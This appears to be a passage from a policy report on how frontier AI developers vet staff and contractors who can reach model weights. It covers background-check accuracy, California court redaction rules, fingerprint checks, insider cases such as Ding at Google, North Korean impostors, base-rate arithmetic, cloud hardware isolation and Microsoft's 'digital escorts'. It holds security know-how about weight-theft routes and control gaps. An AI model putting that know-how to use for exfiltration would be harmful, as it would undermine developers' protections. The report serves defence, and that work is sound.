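The regulated reports were no more accurate overall than the unregulated ones. According to the CFPB, 74 percent of all the charges on participants' reports had no match in the state's records. A few people can raise this figure a great deal, since one report wrongly listed 50 charges for a participant with two drug convictions. University of Maryland's *Study Shows Background Checks Don't Always Check Out* apparently describes the same participant, whose convictions were decades old. He had once used an alias similar to that of a man with a long record, and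 the checks linked him to that man's charges, including attempted murder.

The 90 percent figure counts a person as a false negative if the vendor missed even one charge. If the vendor missed one of someone's six charges, an employer would still see the other five. The figure therefore does not mean that nine in ten people with records had clear reports, which is roughly how The Society Pages describes the equivalent figure for the unregulated checks. Some of the omissions may also have been lawful, because the state's files include arrests too old for a vendor to report.

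The Society Pages also notes that the participants all had criminal records. Most AI engineers probably do not, so a vendor checking them would usually have no conviction to miss. The share of clear reports that are wrong is more useful to a developer, and it depends on how many of its staff have convictions.

Suppose 50 of a developer's 1,000 engineers have a reportable conviction. If the vendor misses one in ten of these people and makes no false matches, 5 of its 955 clear reports are wrong, or about 0.5 percent. If it misses half of them, 25 of its 975 clear reports are wrong, or about 2.6 percent. Most clear reports are right in both cases because most of the engineers have no reportable conviction, so a long run of clear reports is poor evidence that a vendor is good at finding records.

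No later study appears to have repeated the comparison on professional staff. *Do ban-the-box policies increase the hiring of applicants with criminal records?*, published in 2025, used records that one employer had obtained from a private screening service. The study did not test the records' accuracy, but they had no offence dates and often did not show whether an offence was a misdemeanour or a felony. A correctly matched record may therefore still lack the facts an employer needs for California's individual assessment.

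### Searching California courts without a date of birth

Matching court records to people has become harder in California since 2021. A state court rule requires courts to leave dates of birth and driver's licence numbers out of their public electronic indexes, but Riverside County's court still let people search for someone's cases by entering either one. All of Us or None, a group that campaigns for people with convictions, sued. In *All of Us or None v. Hamrick* (2021), the California Court of Appeal held that the rule forbids such searches too.

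Trade associations asked the California Supreme Court to review the case, predicting in their *Amicus Letter* (2021) "an utter disaster in nearly every sector of the California economy". Fliegel reports in *Continuing Privacy Headache for Ordering Criminal Background Checks in California* that the court declined that September. The legislature then passed a bill to allow searches by date of birth, but the governor vetoed it in September 2022.

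The decision concerned one county, but others followed it. *The California Legislature Must Protect the Public by Allowing Background Checks*, by CDIA, a trade association for data companies, reports that 11 counties, together holding more than half the state's population, removed dates of birth. In February 2024 Los Angeles County stopped letting the public search even by month and year of birth.

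The change mainly affects people whose names match someone in the index. *California redaction laws stall CRAs in performing background checks*, by InformData, which supplies court data to vendors, reports that in July 2021 the company's researchers could still clear anyone whose name brought up no cases, but had to put possible matches on hold until they found another way to confirm the date of birth. Fliegel warned that vendors might return some searches as "unperformable", especially for people with common names. A developer in a hurry to fill a job might treat such a result as clear.

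The predicted disaster does not seem to have happened. The *California DOB Tracker*, apparently a copy of InformData's list, indicates that in March 2026 screeners could still confirm a full date of birth in every county, including San Francisco, San Mateo and Santa Clara, usually through a clerk or the case documents. The list may be too optimistic about some counties. It mentions help from clerks in Riverside, but Riverside Superior Court (2024) announced that its clerks would no longer search or verify records by date of birth for third parties. People can still request a search for their own cases if they show identification. Fliegel suggests that employers consider getting records directly from candidates, after checking the legal limits.

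### Fingerprint checks and missing outcomes

A fingerprint search of FBI files avoids most of these matching problems. If police in Ohio fingerprinted Calder when they arrested her, the search would find the case under her old surname, even if nobody knew she had lived there.

A check of state criminal records would not find a person's offence if the police did not take their fingerprints. Goggins and DeBacco (2024), in *Survey of State Criminal History Information Systems, 2022*, asked state record offices whether police routinely release people with a citation instead of fingerprinting them. Sixteen states said police do this for all types of offence, including felonies, and another 27 said they do it for misdemeanours and minor violations.

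Case outcomes are often missing too. On average, the states had a final outcome on file for 73 percent of arrests at the end of 2022. The figure was 91 percent in New Jersey, 63 percent in California and 17 percent in Mississippi. These figures may be too high, because 30 states count an arrest as complete once they have an outcome for any part of it, even if other charges remain open. Twenty-seven states had a combined backlog of more than 4.2 million court outcomes to enter in their databases. In 11 states, clerks were unable to link a quarter or more of the outcomes they received to any arrest.

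The FBI's copies of state records can be less complete than the originals. For 26 states, the FBI keeps the fingerprints and gets the case history from the state. California was not among them in 2023, so an FBI search on someone arrested there may depend partly on the FBI's copy.

An arrest record that doesn't show how the case ended can make an innocent person look suspicious. NELP, a group that campaigns for workers' rights, argued in *Faulty FBI Background Checks for Employment* (2015) that these gaps harm people of color most, because police arrest them more often and many of the arrests never lead to a conviction. A California developer that saw an arrest with no outcome would have to find out from the court how the case ended before deciding whether to consider the arrest.

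| | Name-based search by a vendor | Fingerprint search of FBI files |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for a match | Name, date of birth and similar details | Fingerprints |
| Conviction under an old surname | Found only if the vendor learns the name | Found if police took fingerprints and reported the arrest |
| Coverage | The courts and databases the vendor chooses | Arrests that police reported with fingerprints |
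| Outcome of the case | Usually available from the court | Often missing |
| Available to a frontier developer | Yes, with the candidate's consent | Generally no |

The FBI runs fingerprint checks for employers only where a law authorises them, as for many jobs in schools and banks. Stewart, who co-wrote the New Jersey study, has suggested that states or the FBI should do more fingerprint-based background checks. That would reduce mistaken matches, but someone would still have to look up the missing outcomes in court records.

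### Legal duties and enforcement

The FCRA requires vendors to follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy". A vendor that makes a mistake breaks this rule only if its procedures were unreasonable. Someone harmed by a vendor's negligence can recover their actual losses. If the violation was wilful, they can instead claim up to $1,000 without proving a loss, and a court can add punitive damages. When a person disputes an entry, the vendor must investigate, usually within 30 days, and remove anything it cannot verify.

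To follow reasonable procedures under the CFPB's 2024 guidance, vendors had to prevent duplicate entries, include a case's outcome if it was available, and leave out sealed and expunged records. They generally had to stop reporting a dismissed charge seven years after the charge, not seven years after the dismissal.

In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew this guidance. ClearStar's *CFPB Withdraws Several Guidance Documents for FCRA and Consumer Reporting Agencies* counts 67 items in the withdrawal notice. Metrey (2025) writes in *Regulatory Reversal* that the agency wanted to reduce regulatory burdens and correct earlier overreach. The law firm NT Lakis says the agency might reinstate some of the documents after a review but will not enforce them in the meantime.

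The withdrawal did not change the statute, and courts can still reach the same conclusions as the guidance. The federal appeals court that covers California had already ruled in 2019 that the seven-year period starts with the charge. But ignoring authoritative guidance can make a violation wilful, so without the guidance people may find it harder to win the larger damages available for wilful violations.

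The CFPB went further in October 2025 by issuing a rule that interprets the FCRA as generally overriding state laws on broad areas of credit reporting, according to Orrick's *CFPB withdraws FCRA interpretive rule and clarifies state preemption* (2025). A vendor might cite the rule to argue that it can report convictions older than California's seven-year limit, but the California Court of Appeal rejected a similar argument in Kemp's case.

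Regulators have brought several cases against vendors that screen job applicants. In 2012 HireRight Solutions paid $2.6 million to settle claims that it had reported expunged convictions and listed the same offence more than once. In 2015 General Information Services and an affiliate agreed to pay $10.5 million to affected people and a $2.5 million penalty in a case that also involved expunged records. In 2019 Sterling Infosystems agreed to pay $6 million and a $2.5 million penalty over claims that included weak name matching and outdated records.

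In all three cases, regulators objected to information that vendors should not have reported. Applicants have a reason to complain if they lose a job over a stranger's conviction, but not if the vendor misses their own, and the employer may never find out about the missed conviction. The law therefore gives vendors a stronger reason to leave out doubtful records than to find every real one. This protects applicants but does little for a developer mainly worried about missed convictions.

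### What a reviewer could ask a vendor

A reviewer might start with the vendor's accreditation. The industry's trade association, the PBSA (2021), has more than 900 member companies and runs an accreditation scheme in which auditors check a vendor's policies and procedures against its standard. Accreditation is some evidence that a vendor has a sensible procedure for matching records to people, but it does not provide an error rate.

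The most useful document would be a list of the sources the vendor searched for each person with access to the weights. It should include the names the vendor searched under, the counties and federal courts it covered, the date of each search and any searches it could not finish. The reviewer could compare the list with the person's CV. If Calder's CV mentions a job in Ohio and the vendor never searched there, her clear report means much less. The reviewer could also check whether the developer gave anyone access while a search was unfinished.

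The reviewer could also ask how often people dispute the vendor's reports and how often the vendor then corrects them. Suppose a vendor issued 100,000 reports in a year, and 5,000 of them listed a criminal record. People disputed 200 of those 5,000, and the vendor corrected 120. The vendor could advertise a dispute rate of 0.2 percent, but the rate among reports that listed a record was 4 percent, and 60 percent of the disputed reports were corrected. These figures probably undercount the mistakes because, as the CFPB noted, people often do not see their reports until after an employer has rejected them, if they see them at all.

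Dispute rates also don't measure missed convictions, since nobody disputes a report for being too favourable. The reviewer could measure those by finding volunteers with known convictions in different counties, getting their consent and ordering reports on them without warning the vendor. The vendor may have no duty to cooperate with an outside reviewer, so the developer would do well to include the right to these records and tests in its contract with the vendor.

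## How well vetting identifies people who steal secrets

Even an error-free background check covers a person's history only up to the day of the search. In the best-documented theft from an AI company, almost everything relevant happened after the check.

### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019 and worked on the software that runs its AI data centres. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes more than two thousand stolen pages about chips, networking hardware and the software that links them, rather than model weights.

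Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that in August the trial judge threw out all seven of former Google engineer Ding's espionage convictions and upheld the seven other convictions. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports a sentence of one day less than a year in prison and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Ding is appealing.

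The dates below come mostly from the indictment, as summarised in the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*.

| Date | Event | Where an employer might have seen it |
|---|---|---|
| 21 May 2022 | First upload to a personal cloud account | Google's own logs |
| June 2022 | A Chinese start-up offers him the post of chief technology officer | Nowhere, unless he declared it |
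| October 2022 to March 2023 | Five months in China, meeting investors | Travel and login records |
| 2 May 2023 | Last of the periodic uploads | Google's own logs |
| By 30 May 2023 | He is running his own Chinese company | Possibly a company register |
| 24 November 2023 | He presents the company at a Beijing conference | Public sources |

Public accounts of the case do not describe how Google screened Ding in 2019. But nothing in them suggests he had a criminal record or had invented a degree, so even a perfect check would probably have found no problem. Yearly re-checks might not have helped much either, because the files were probably already in his personal account by the time a search of Chinese company registers could have found his company.

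A counterintelligence check could have missed him too. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge's finding that nothing at trial linked Ding's colleagues in China to the government. The judge thought the evidence showed at most that by late 2023, well after the uploads, Ding hoped to make money from the Chinese government. There may have been no government ties for an investigator to find in 2022.

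Google's own systems held better evidence. According to the indictment, Ding evaded its data-loss software by pasting text into a notes application and converting the notes to PDFs. While he was in China in December 2023, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google building to make it look as if he was there. Comparing badge scans with login locations might have exposed the deception. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026), Google cut off his network access after learning about the conference presentation and his company.

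### The OpenAI recorder and two other cases

In October 2026 federal prosecutors charged a Saudi engineer at OpenAI with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. He has pleaded not guilty. *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026) summarises the complaint, which alleges that on 30 September staff found a recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room the engineer had no authority to enter. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's security team found a similar recorder in his bag on 5 October. OpenAI dismissed him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights.

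The Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI joined the company in July 2025. *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (Combs, 2026) cites a LinkedIn profile that lists an earlier job at Meta. An ordinary background check could have confirmed that job, and prosecutors have not publicly pointed to a criminal record that such a check should have found.

They are concerned about his contacts. Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reports their claim that he communicated often with a member of the Saudi royal family, who tried several times to recruit him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia. If this began before July 2025, a good interviewer might have learned of it. The interviewer would still have found it hard to judge, because the royal family has thousands of members and AI engineers receive many job offers.

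The other alleged warning signs came after he was hired. A court filing reported by AsiaOne accuses him of using an internal AI tool to find out which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers. Prosecutors also say he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*). The original complaint does not allege spying. In a later filing, prosecutors wrote that he might have wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both. Because even investigators with search warrants are unsure of his motive, a recruiter is unlikely to have been able to predict it fifteen months earlier.

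Some people who steal secrets show warning signs before they are hired. Chenguang Gong, an engineer, received 46 months in prison for stealing trade secrets from a Californian company that develops missile-detection technology. He took more than 3,600 files, according to the US Department of Justice. For years before the company hired him in January 2023, Gong had been applying to Chinese government "talent programmes", which pay experts to bring their skills to China. He began copying files within about three months of being hired. A perfect check would have found the applications, but a screening vendor has no access to the Chinese agencies that received them. Lyons told senators that a technology company likewise cannot know whether a new employee draws a second salary from a programme linked to the Chinese military.

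Ahmad Abouammo's case looks more like Ding's. The US Department of Justice's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo* records a guilty verdict for acting as an agent of a foreign government. Abouammo worked at Twitter and gave Saudi Arabia information about the company's users. He had already started the job when he met the Saudi official who later gave him a luxury watch.

### Applicants with false identities

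Some insiders deceive their employers from the start. North Korea has thousands of IT workers who take remote jobs under other people's names and send most of their pay home. UN experts have estimated the income at $250 million to $600 million a year.

In June 2025 the Justice Department announced searches of 29 suspected laptop farms in 16 states. In one scheme it described, the organisers used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get jobs at over 100 companies. One worker allegedly accessed export-controlled files at a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. In July a judge sentenced Christina Chapman, who ran a laptop farm from her home in Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison. Her case involved 68 stolen identities, 309 US companies and more than $17 million.

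AI developers are targets too. Amazon's security chief said in December 2025 that the company had blocked more than 1,800 suspected North Korean applicants since April 2024. Constantin reports that Anthropic told investors in its stock-market filing that people using false identities had tried to get jobs there and that it expected more to try. The passage she quotes does not link these people to North Korea. No public case appears to involve a North Korean hire reaching a frontier developer's weights. Most such hires seem to want a salary, though some have stolen code and demanded a ransom for it.

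Someone using a stolen identity can pass a record check because the vendor searches the victim's records. In 2024 KnowBe4, which trains staff to recognise security threats, disclosed that it had hired a North Korean worker after four video interviews and a clear background check. The worker used a real American's identity and an altered photograph. The company found out when his new work laptop started loading malware.

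The records were genuine and belonged to a real person with a clean history, so vendors' matching errors, though serious, played no part in this case. A more accurate vendor would have reported the same thing with more confidence. Fingerprints might not help either, because a search on someone whom US police have never arrested normally finds nothing, which looks the same as a clean record.

The employer has to confirm that the documents belong to the person presenting them. It can examine the originals in person, hand over the laptop at an office, and telephone former managers on numbers it found itself. These steps cost little compared with an engineer's salary. They are also more likely to work than most vetting, because the employer is checking facts rather than predicting behaviour.

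### People who held clearances

Government clearance investigations go much deeper than anything a private employer can buy, and people who passed them have still betrayed secrets.

Aldrich Ames joined the CIA in 1962 and began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985, when he was short of money during a divorce. No investigator could have found those money problems in 1962. He also passed lie-detector tests in 1986 and 1991, while he was spying. Vetting could have caught Ana Montes at hiring, because Cuban intelligence had already recruited her when she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency in 1985, but the agency missed it and she spied for sixteen years.

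In other cases the government knew about a problem and still hired the person or granted a clearance. The CIA hired Edward Lee Howard in 1981 although he had admitted using drugs. It dismissed him two years later, after further lie-detector tests, and he gave its secrets to the Soviet Union. Jack Teixeira, an air national guardsman who posted classified documents online, got a top-secret clearance although he had been suspended from high school over remarks about weapons and racial threats. Local police had refused him a firearms permit because of those remarks.

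The Defense Department's personnel security research centre, PERSEREC, has studied American espionage cases dating back to 1947. Its 2017 study covers 209 people. An earlier study found that about two-thirds of those who started spying after 1990 had approached the foreign government themselves. Very few seem to have taken their jobs in order to spy. There does not seem to be a reliable count of how many had disqualifying facts in their past when they were first cleared. The researchers worked largely from press reports and court records rather than clearance files, and the standards for a clearance have changed over the decades.

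A count of known spies who had clean records when they were hired would be easy to misread. If investigators rejected every applicant with a disqualifying history, all known spies would have had clean records at entry, even if dozens of the rejected applicants would have spied. The known cases show that entry checks miss some people, but not how many spies the checks kept out.

### The arithmetic of rare insiders

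Predicting who will steal is difficult mainly because so few people do. Suppose 2 of a developer's 2,000 staff are malicious insiders, and its screening flags half of malicious insiders and 5 percent of everyone else. It would flag 1 of the 2 insiders and about 100 of the 1,998 honest staff, so only about 1 in 100 of the people flagged would be an insider.

The general rule comes from Bayes' theorem. If *b* is the share of staff who are insiders, *s* the share of insiders the screen catches and *f* the share of honest staff it wrongly flags, then the share of flagged people who are insiders is

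*sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

Here *b* is 0.001, *s* is 0.5 and *f* is 0.05, so about 1 percent of flags would be correct. Catching every insider would raise this only to about 2 percent. For half of the flags to be correct, the developer would have to reduce the number of people it wrongly flags from 100 to 1.

*The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a US National Academies review of the evidence on lie detectors, gives a similar example. In it, 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies, take a fairly accurate test. The examiners could set the test either to catch most of the spies or to avoid accusing innocent people.

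| | Hypothetical developer | Polygraph set to catch most spies | Polygraph set to spare the innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| People screened | 2,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Insiders or spies caught | 1 of 2 | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Innocent people flagged | About 100 | 1,598 | 39 |
| Chance that a flagged person is guilty | 1 in 101 | About 1 in 200 | About 1 in 20 |

The first setting puts nearly 1,600 innocent people under suspicion, and the second misses 8 of the 10 spies. The Academies concluded that the test was not accurate enough for agencies to rely on in screening employees.

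Nobody knows how many insiders an AI developer has, and the number may be higher than two in 2,000. Lyons argued that most economic espionage goes unreported and that the Justice Department brings only ten to twenty cases a year against thousands of incidents. He was advocating new laws and gave no source for the thousands, but companies do have reasons to keep quiet about thefts. If the number were ten times higher, at 20 in 2,000, the same screen would catch 10 insiders and wrongly flag 99 other people. About one in eleven flagged people would be an insider, so most would still be innocent.

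### What vetting can do besides prediction

These figures are a strong argument against dismissing everyone a screen flags, but a weaker one against screening. In the example, a flagged person is about ten times as likely to be an insider as an average employee, and the risk among those who pass has almost halved. The developer could look more closely at the 101 flagged people. If a second, independent review caught four-fifths of insiders and wrongly flagged 5 percent of honest people, it would flag about five honest staff and, usually, the insider. The second review would have to rely on different evidence, because asking the same vendor to search the same courts again would repeat the first review's mistakes.

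Vetting may also deter people. Someone with a false identity might apply elsewhere after learning that the job starts with an in-person document check. The Academies accepted that even an inaccurate polygraph could discourage spies and prompt confessions, as long as people believed it worked. The size of this effect for AI developers is unknown because people who were deterred from applying can't be counted, and the 1,800 applicants Amazon blocked suggest that many are willing to try.

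An employer can also use vetting to find people who could be pressured into stealing, such as an engineer with large debts. The engineer has done nothing wrong, and most people in debt never steal anything. Within the limits of employment law, the employer might offer financial help or keep the engineer off the few jobs that involve copying the weights. This works only if the employer repeats the vetting, because money troubles can start long after hiring, as Ames's did more than twenty years after he joined the CIA.

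The best case for vetting may be that it makes monitoring more useful. If staff must declare outside jobs, foreign income and long trips, a security team can compare those declarations with its logs. Ding's hidden second job allegedly broke his employment agreement and a code of conduct he had signed. If Google had known about the job, it could have acted without proving espionage. Colleagues can also notice warning signs. Teixeira's supervisors caught him taking notes on classified material months before his arrest and told him to stop, but he kept his access.

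Access limits do not depend on judging character. DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) report in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* that researchers responded to the alleged recording by calling for tighter controls on what employees can access.

### What "vetting quality" can mean

A developer cannot measure the quality of its vetting by counting thefts. Suppose two developers each have two malicious applicants, and one developer's vetting catches 80 percent of such people while the other's catches 40 percent. The worse process would still catch at least as many as the better one about 35 percent of the time. Even that comparison assumes somebody eventually discovers every malicious applicant who was hired.

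The quality of vetting has to be defined more narrowly, as how reliably the process finds existing facts and how well the company responds to them. A developer can measure how many people with access to model weights were checked before they received it, and how long alerts wait before someone reads them. It can also run tests with known answers, such as having a consenting tester apply for a remote job under an invented identity to see at which step, if any, the staff notice. Twenty such attempts would provide more evidence about its identity checks than years without a known impostor.

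## Contractors and cloud data-centre workers

A developer can test how well it vets its own staff, but many of the people who could access its model weights work for other companies. Many frontier developers rent computing power, and there may be several contracts between a developer and the technician who replaces failed chips.

### The chain of employers

Suppose the San Francisco developer trains its models on chips it rents from a cloud provider. The provider leases the building from a data-centre operator, which pays a security company for guards. A staffing firm supplies some of the provider's technicians. When a server breaks under warranty, its manufacturer sends someone to repair it. Each company usually screens its own workers and keeps the results.

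| Worker | Who screens them and holds the file | Contract that could require the check |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's engineer | Developer | None needed, since the developer sets its own policy |
| Cloud administrator | Cloud provider | Developer's agreement with the cloud provider |
| Contract technician | Staffing firm | Cloud provider's agreement with the staffing firm |
| Building engineer | Data-centre operator | Cloud provider's lease |
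| Repair technician | Manufacturer, or a local firm it hires | Cloud provider's support agreement |
| Guard | Security company | Operator's agreement with the security company |

The developer has a contract only with the cloud provider. If it wanted better screening of the guards, it would have to ask the provider, which would ask the operator, which would ask the security company. The chain is shorter for Google, which runs many of its own data centres, and longer when the cloud provider is a tenant. CoreWeave, a cloud company whose customers include OpenAI, has rented space from companies such as Core Scientific, so a promise about CoreWeave's employees would not cover everyone in the building.

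A security guard in California may have passed a stronger background check than a frontier AI developer's engineers. California checks guards' fingerprints against state and FBI records before licensing them, while a frontier developer generally can't get that check on its own staff.

### Physical and administrative reach

A guard usually has only physical access, which means they can touch the servers or drives. A cloud administrator may have only administrative access, through an account that controls the machines and that they may be able to use from another country.

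Encryption limits what data a person can get through physical access to the hardware. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes always-on encryption for storage, memory and network traffic. A technician who walked out with an encrypted drive could not read it without the key. AWS also keeps drives that held customer data under its control until it has securely decommissioned them.

A chip has to decrypt a model's weights to use them, and an administrator who controls the machine might then read them from memory. Hardware isolation makes this harder by keeping the decrypted weights in memory that the rest of the machine can't read. The chip also produces a signed record of the code it is running, and the developer releases the decryption key only if that code is the version it approved. The administrator could still switch the machine off, but should not be able to copy the weights.

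Current chips do this only partly. The *Security Architecture Overview* for the SL5 standard notes that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on the computer's main processor for some of the protection, and that the threat models for commercial AI chips exclude physical attacks. A skilled technician able to attach probes to a running server would therefore still be a danger.

| Worker | If only the drives are encrypted | With hardware isolation as well, and keys held by the developer |
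|---|---|---|
| Guard or cleaner | Could let in a thief or plug in a device | Much the same |
| Technician who only replaces drives | Gets unreadable data | Gets unreadable data |
| Technician who works on running servers | Could tamper with them or try to read memory | Could try a physical attack on the chip |
| Cloud administrator | Could read the weights from memory | Could shut down machines, but should not be able to read the weights |
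| Developer's staff who control the keys or approve code | Could obtain the weights | Could obtain the weights |

If its workloads are well isolated, a developer could worry less about how its cloud provider vets administrators. It would still need to trust whoever repairs running servers, and those people may work for a company the developer has never heard of.

None of this protects copies of model weights outside the data centre. In her May talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops, though she expected this to become less common.

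### What cloud providers publish

AWS publishes more about how people enter its data centres than about how it screens them. According to AWS, employees must give a business reason for entering, and their access ends when the approved time runs out. An AWS employee must apply for any outsider's access. Supervisors watch the gate guards on camera, and managers review the list of staff with routine access. Separate teams run the systems that grant administrative access and the systems that monitor it, so one person should not be able to misuse an account and hide the evidence.

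*Third party vendors*, a page by AWS customer FundApps, covers AWS's staff screening in one sentence. That sentence repeats AWS's policy of running criminal checks on employees before hiring them, as far as the law permits and in keeping with their position and level of access. It does not mention contractors.

In its standard data-processing terms, Google has promised "reasonably appropriate" background checks within the limits of local law. Oracle has described using an outside agency to screen new hires in the United States, with different checks elsewhere. Microsoft has gone further, describing a cloud background check that it repeats every two years. A developer could not learn from any of these statements whether a particular technician had passed, or what result would have disqualified them.

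According to the personal website wilsonmar, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google have also published their answers to a standard security questionnaire. The current version of the questionnaire asks whether the provider has a policy for screening new workers, including contractors, but a "yes" is only the provider's own statement that it has one.

### What federal rules add

When the US government rents cloud services for sensitive work, it sets the depth of the screening itself. Providers need authorisation from FedRAMP, the federal programme that reviews cloud security, and have to show how they screen staff who handle sensitive data. The Defense Department adds its own conditions, which its IT agency sets out in DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025). The January 2025 version had these minimums:

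| Impact level | Information | Who could have access | Government investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public or other uncontrolled information | Anyone, including foreign persons | Tier 1 |
| 4 | Controlled but unclassified | US citizens, nationals and other US persons | Tier 2 |
| 5 | Controlled, including some national security systems | As for level 4 | Tier 2, or Tier 4 for access to customer data |
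| 6 | Classified up to secret | US citizens | Tier 3 or 5, depending on the job |

Investigations range from Tier 1, the most basic, to Tier 5, the most thorough. The provider also had to screen people before giving them access and repeat the screening as often as the government required.

DISA tightened these rules in June 2026. A Tier 3 investigation is now the minimum at levels 4, 5 and 6, according to *DoW CSP SRG V1R7* (2026) by InfusionPoints, a consultancy that prepares cloud companies for assessments. The guide also treats everyone with access to the systems as an administrator, so the requirement can reach support staff, developers and outside contractors. InfusionPoints advises companies to list anyone who doesn't meet the requirement in a remediation plan and agree interim access with the government, so a reviewer can't assume that everyone working on a level 4 cloud already has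 a Tier 3 investigation.

A developer that rents ordinary commercial capacity gets none of this by default. Its provider can't order Tier 3 investigations for commercial work, because they depend on government sponsorship. Copying the citizenship rule would exclude Anil Rao, the hypothetical Indian researcher, until he got a green card, and Thiergart argued that AI companies have many non-citizen technical staff whom they can't replace.

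### Microsoft's digital escorts

In July 2025 the investigative newsroom ProPublica revealed that engineers in China had been helping to maintain Microsoft's cloud for the Defense Department. Microsoft had used foreign engineers on this work for nearly a decade. The systems held data at levels 4 and 5, which the department did not allow foreign persons to access. To work around this rule, Microsoft had Americans with security clearances, called "digital escorts", enter the engineers' commands.

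An engineer in China would take on a support request, meet an escort on a video call, briefly describe the job and send the commands, which the escort would copy into the government's system. One escort told ProPublica that their employer, the staffing firm Insight Global, had a team of about 50 who dealt with engineers in China hundreds of times a month.

Insight Global advertised escort jobs in January 2025 with pay starting at $18 an hour. The main requirement was a secret clearance, while technical skills were "highly preferred". Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the escort system, admitted that escorts would have no idea if a script called "fix_servers.sh" actually did something malicious, but he thought it could disrupt only a limited number of systems. Microsoft replied that the foreign engineers had no direct access, and that it also reviewed requests internally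 and checked code automatically. ProPublica did not identify any attack through this route, but escorts could not have reported attacks they failed to recognise.

Cost was a large part of the reason. Indy Crowley, who presented the idea to the government for Microsoft, recalled that defence officials suggested hiring US citizens to maintain the cloud directly. He thought that would be too expensive, and called escorts "the path of least resistance".

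Microsoft insisted it had disclosed the arrangement. ProPublica then obtained the 125-page security plan Microsoft had given the department in February 2025. About two-thirds of the way through, Microsoft explained that screened operators escort "non-screened personnel". It did not mention that these people might be foreigners working abroad, or that the escorts might work for a staffing firm. DISA accepted the plan. Kratos, the outside assessor, had seen demonstrations of the escort process that Microsoft had not given directly to federal officials. Microsoft paid Kratos for its assessments, as the federal system expects, but Kratos denied that this affected its findings.

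Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for the Defense Department's systems that July. In August, ProPublica reported, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a formal letter of concern, a new outside audit and an investigation into whether the engineers had added anything to the code. New rules in September barred workers from adversarial countries and required escorts to be technically qualified in the systems they supervised, according to ProPublica. The rules also required providers to log the escort, the foreign worker, the worker's country and the commands. ProPublica reported that Hegseth had written in July that foreign engineers should "NEVER" have access to the department's systems, but the September rules still allowed escorted engineers from foreign countries not considered adversarial.

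Congress then put a ban into law, but accounts differ on whether it depends on location or citizenship. Dudley and Burke (2025), in *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work*, describe it as covering people based in China and other adversarial countries. Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025) also describes a test of physical location. GovWin IQ's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* instead describes a ban on citizens of those countries, which would also exclude a Chinese citizen with a green card who works in Seattle. According to GovWin IQ, the ban covers indirect access and applies even when an American supervises the work. InfusionPoints reports that by June 2026, DISA accepted escorts only for physical visits by people with no electronic access, such as cleaners and delivery workers.

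Hegseth acknowledged that Microsoft had designed the programme to comply with contracting rules. An auditor who sampled the escorts' files would probably have found valid clearances, because the company chose escorts for their clearances. The people who decided which commands to run had not been through that screening. A reviewer of an AI developer's cloud should therefore ask who writes the commands that reach the servers, as well as who holds the accounts.

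The reviewer should also ask for details before accepting a provider's description. *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft's Cloud Was "a Pile of Shit"* (Dudley and Burke, 2026) reports that FedRAMP authorised another large Microsoft product even though its reviewers had complained about missing security documentation and could not vouch for the product's security.

### Why developers rarely see subcontractors' results

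A developer has less power over a cloud provider than the Defense Department does, and it has legal reasons not to ask for individual workers' vetting results. If a developer read the reports on a staffing firm's technicians and chose which of them could work on its servers, a court or labour agency might decide that it was their joint employer. The developer could then share liability for unpaid wages or discrimination. The tests differ between areas of law, but control over hiring and firing usually counts. It is safer for the developer to ask the firm to confirm that everyone it sends has passed an agreed check, because the firm still decides whom to send.

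Privacy law is another obstacle. A technician who agreed to a staffing firm's check has not necessarily agreed to let the firm share the report with a cloud provider and an AI developer, and laws on sharing such reports may forbid it. Providers also have security reasons for keeping staff lists private. AWS discloses its data centre locations only to employees and contractors who need to be there, and a list of named technicians would help anyone who wanted to bribe one.

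The developer therefore usually gets a general assurance from the provider, which may itself depend on assurances from other companies. Ruth Calder, the hypothetical engineer, wasn't checked as a contractor because her staffing agency and the developer each assumed the other had checked her. A longer chain of companies creates more opportunities for that mistake.

### Flow-down clauses and audit rights

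A flow-down clause requires a supplier to include a requirement from its own contract in its contracts with subcontractors. An AI developer's clause might require people to pass identity, employment and criminal-record checks, as far as local law allows, before they can touch or control the servers it uses. If the cloud provider left this requirement out of its subcontracts, the developer could claim breach of contract.

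The clause works only if every company includes it. Suppose a requirement has to pass through three contracts to reach the guards' employer, and each company includes it 95 percent of the time. The requirement would reach the employer about 86 percent of the time. The employer would still have to run the checks.

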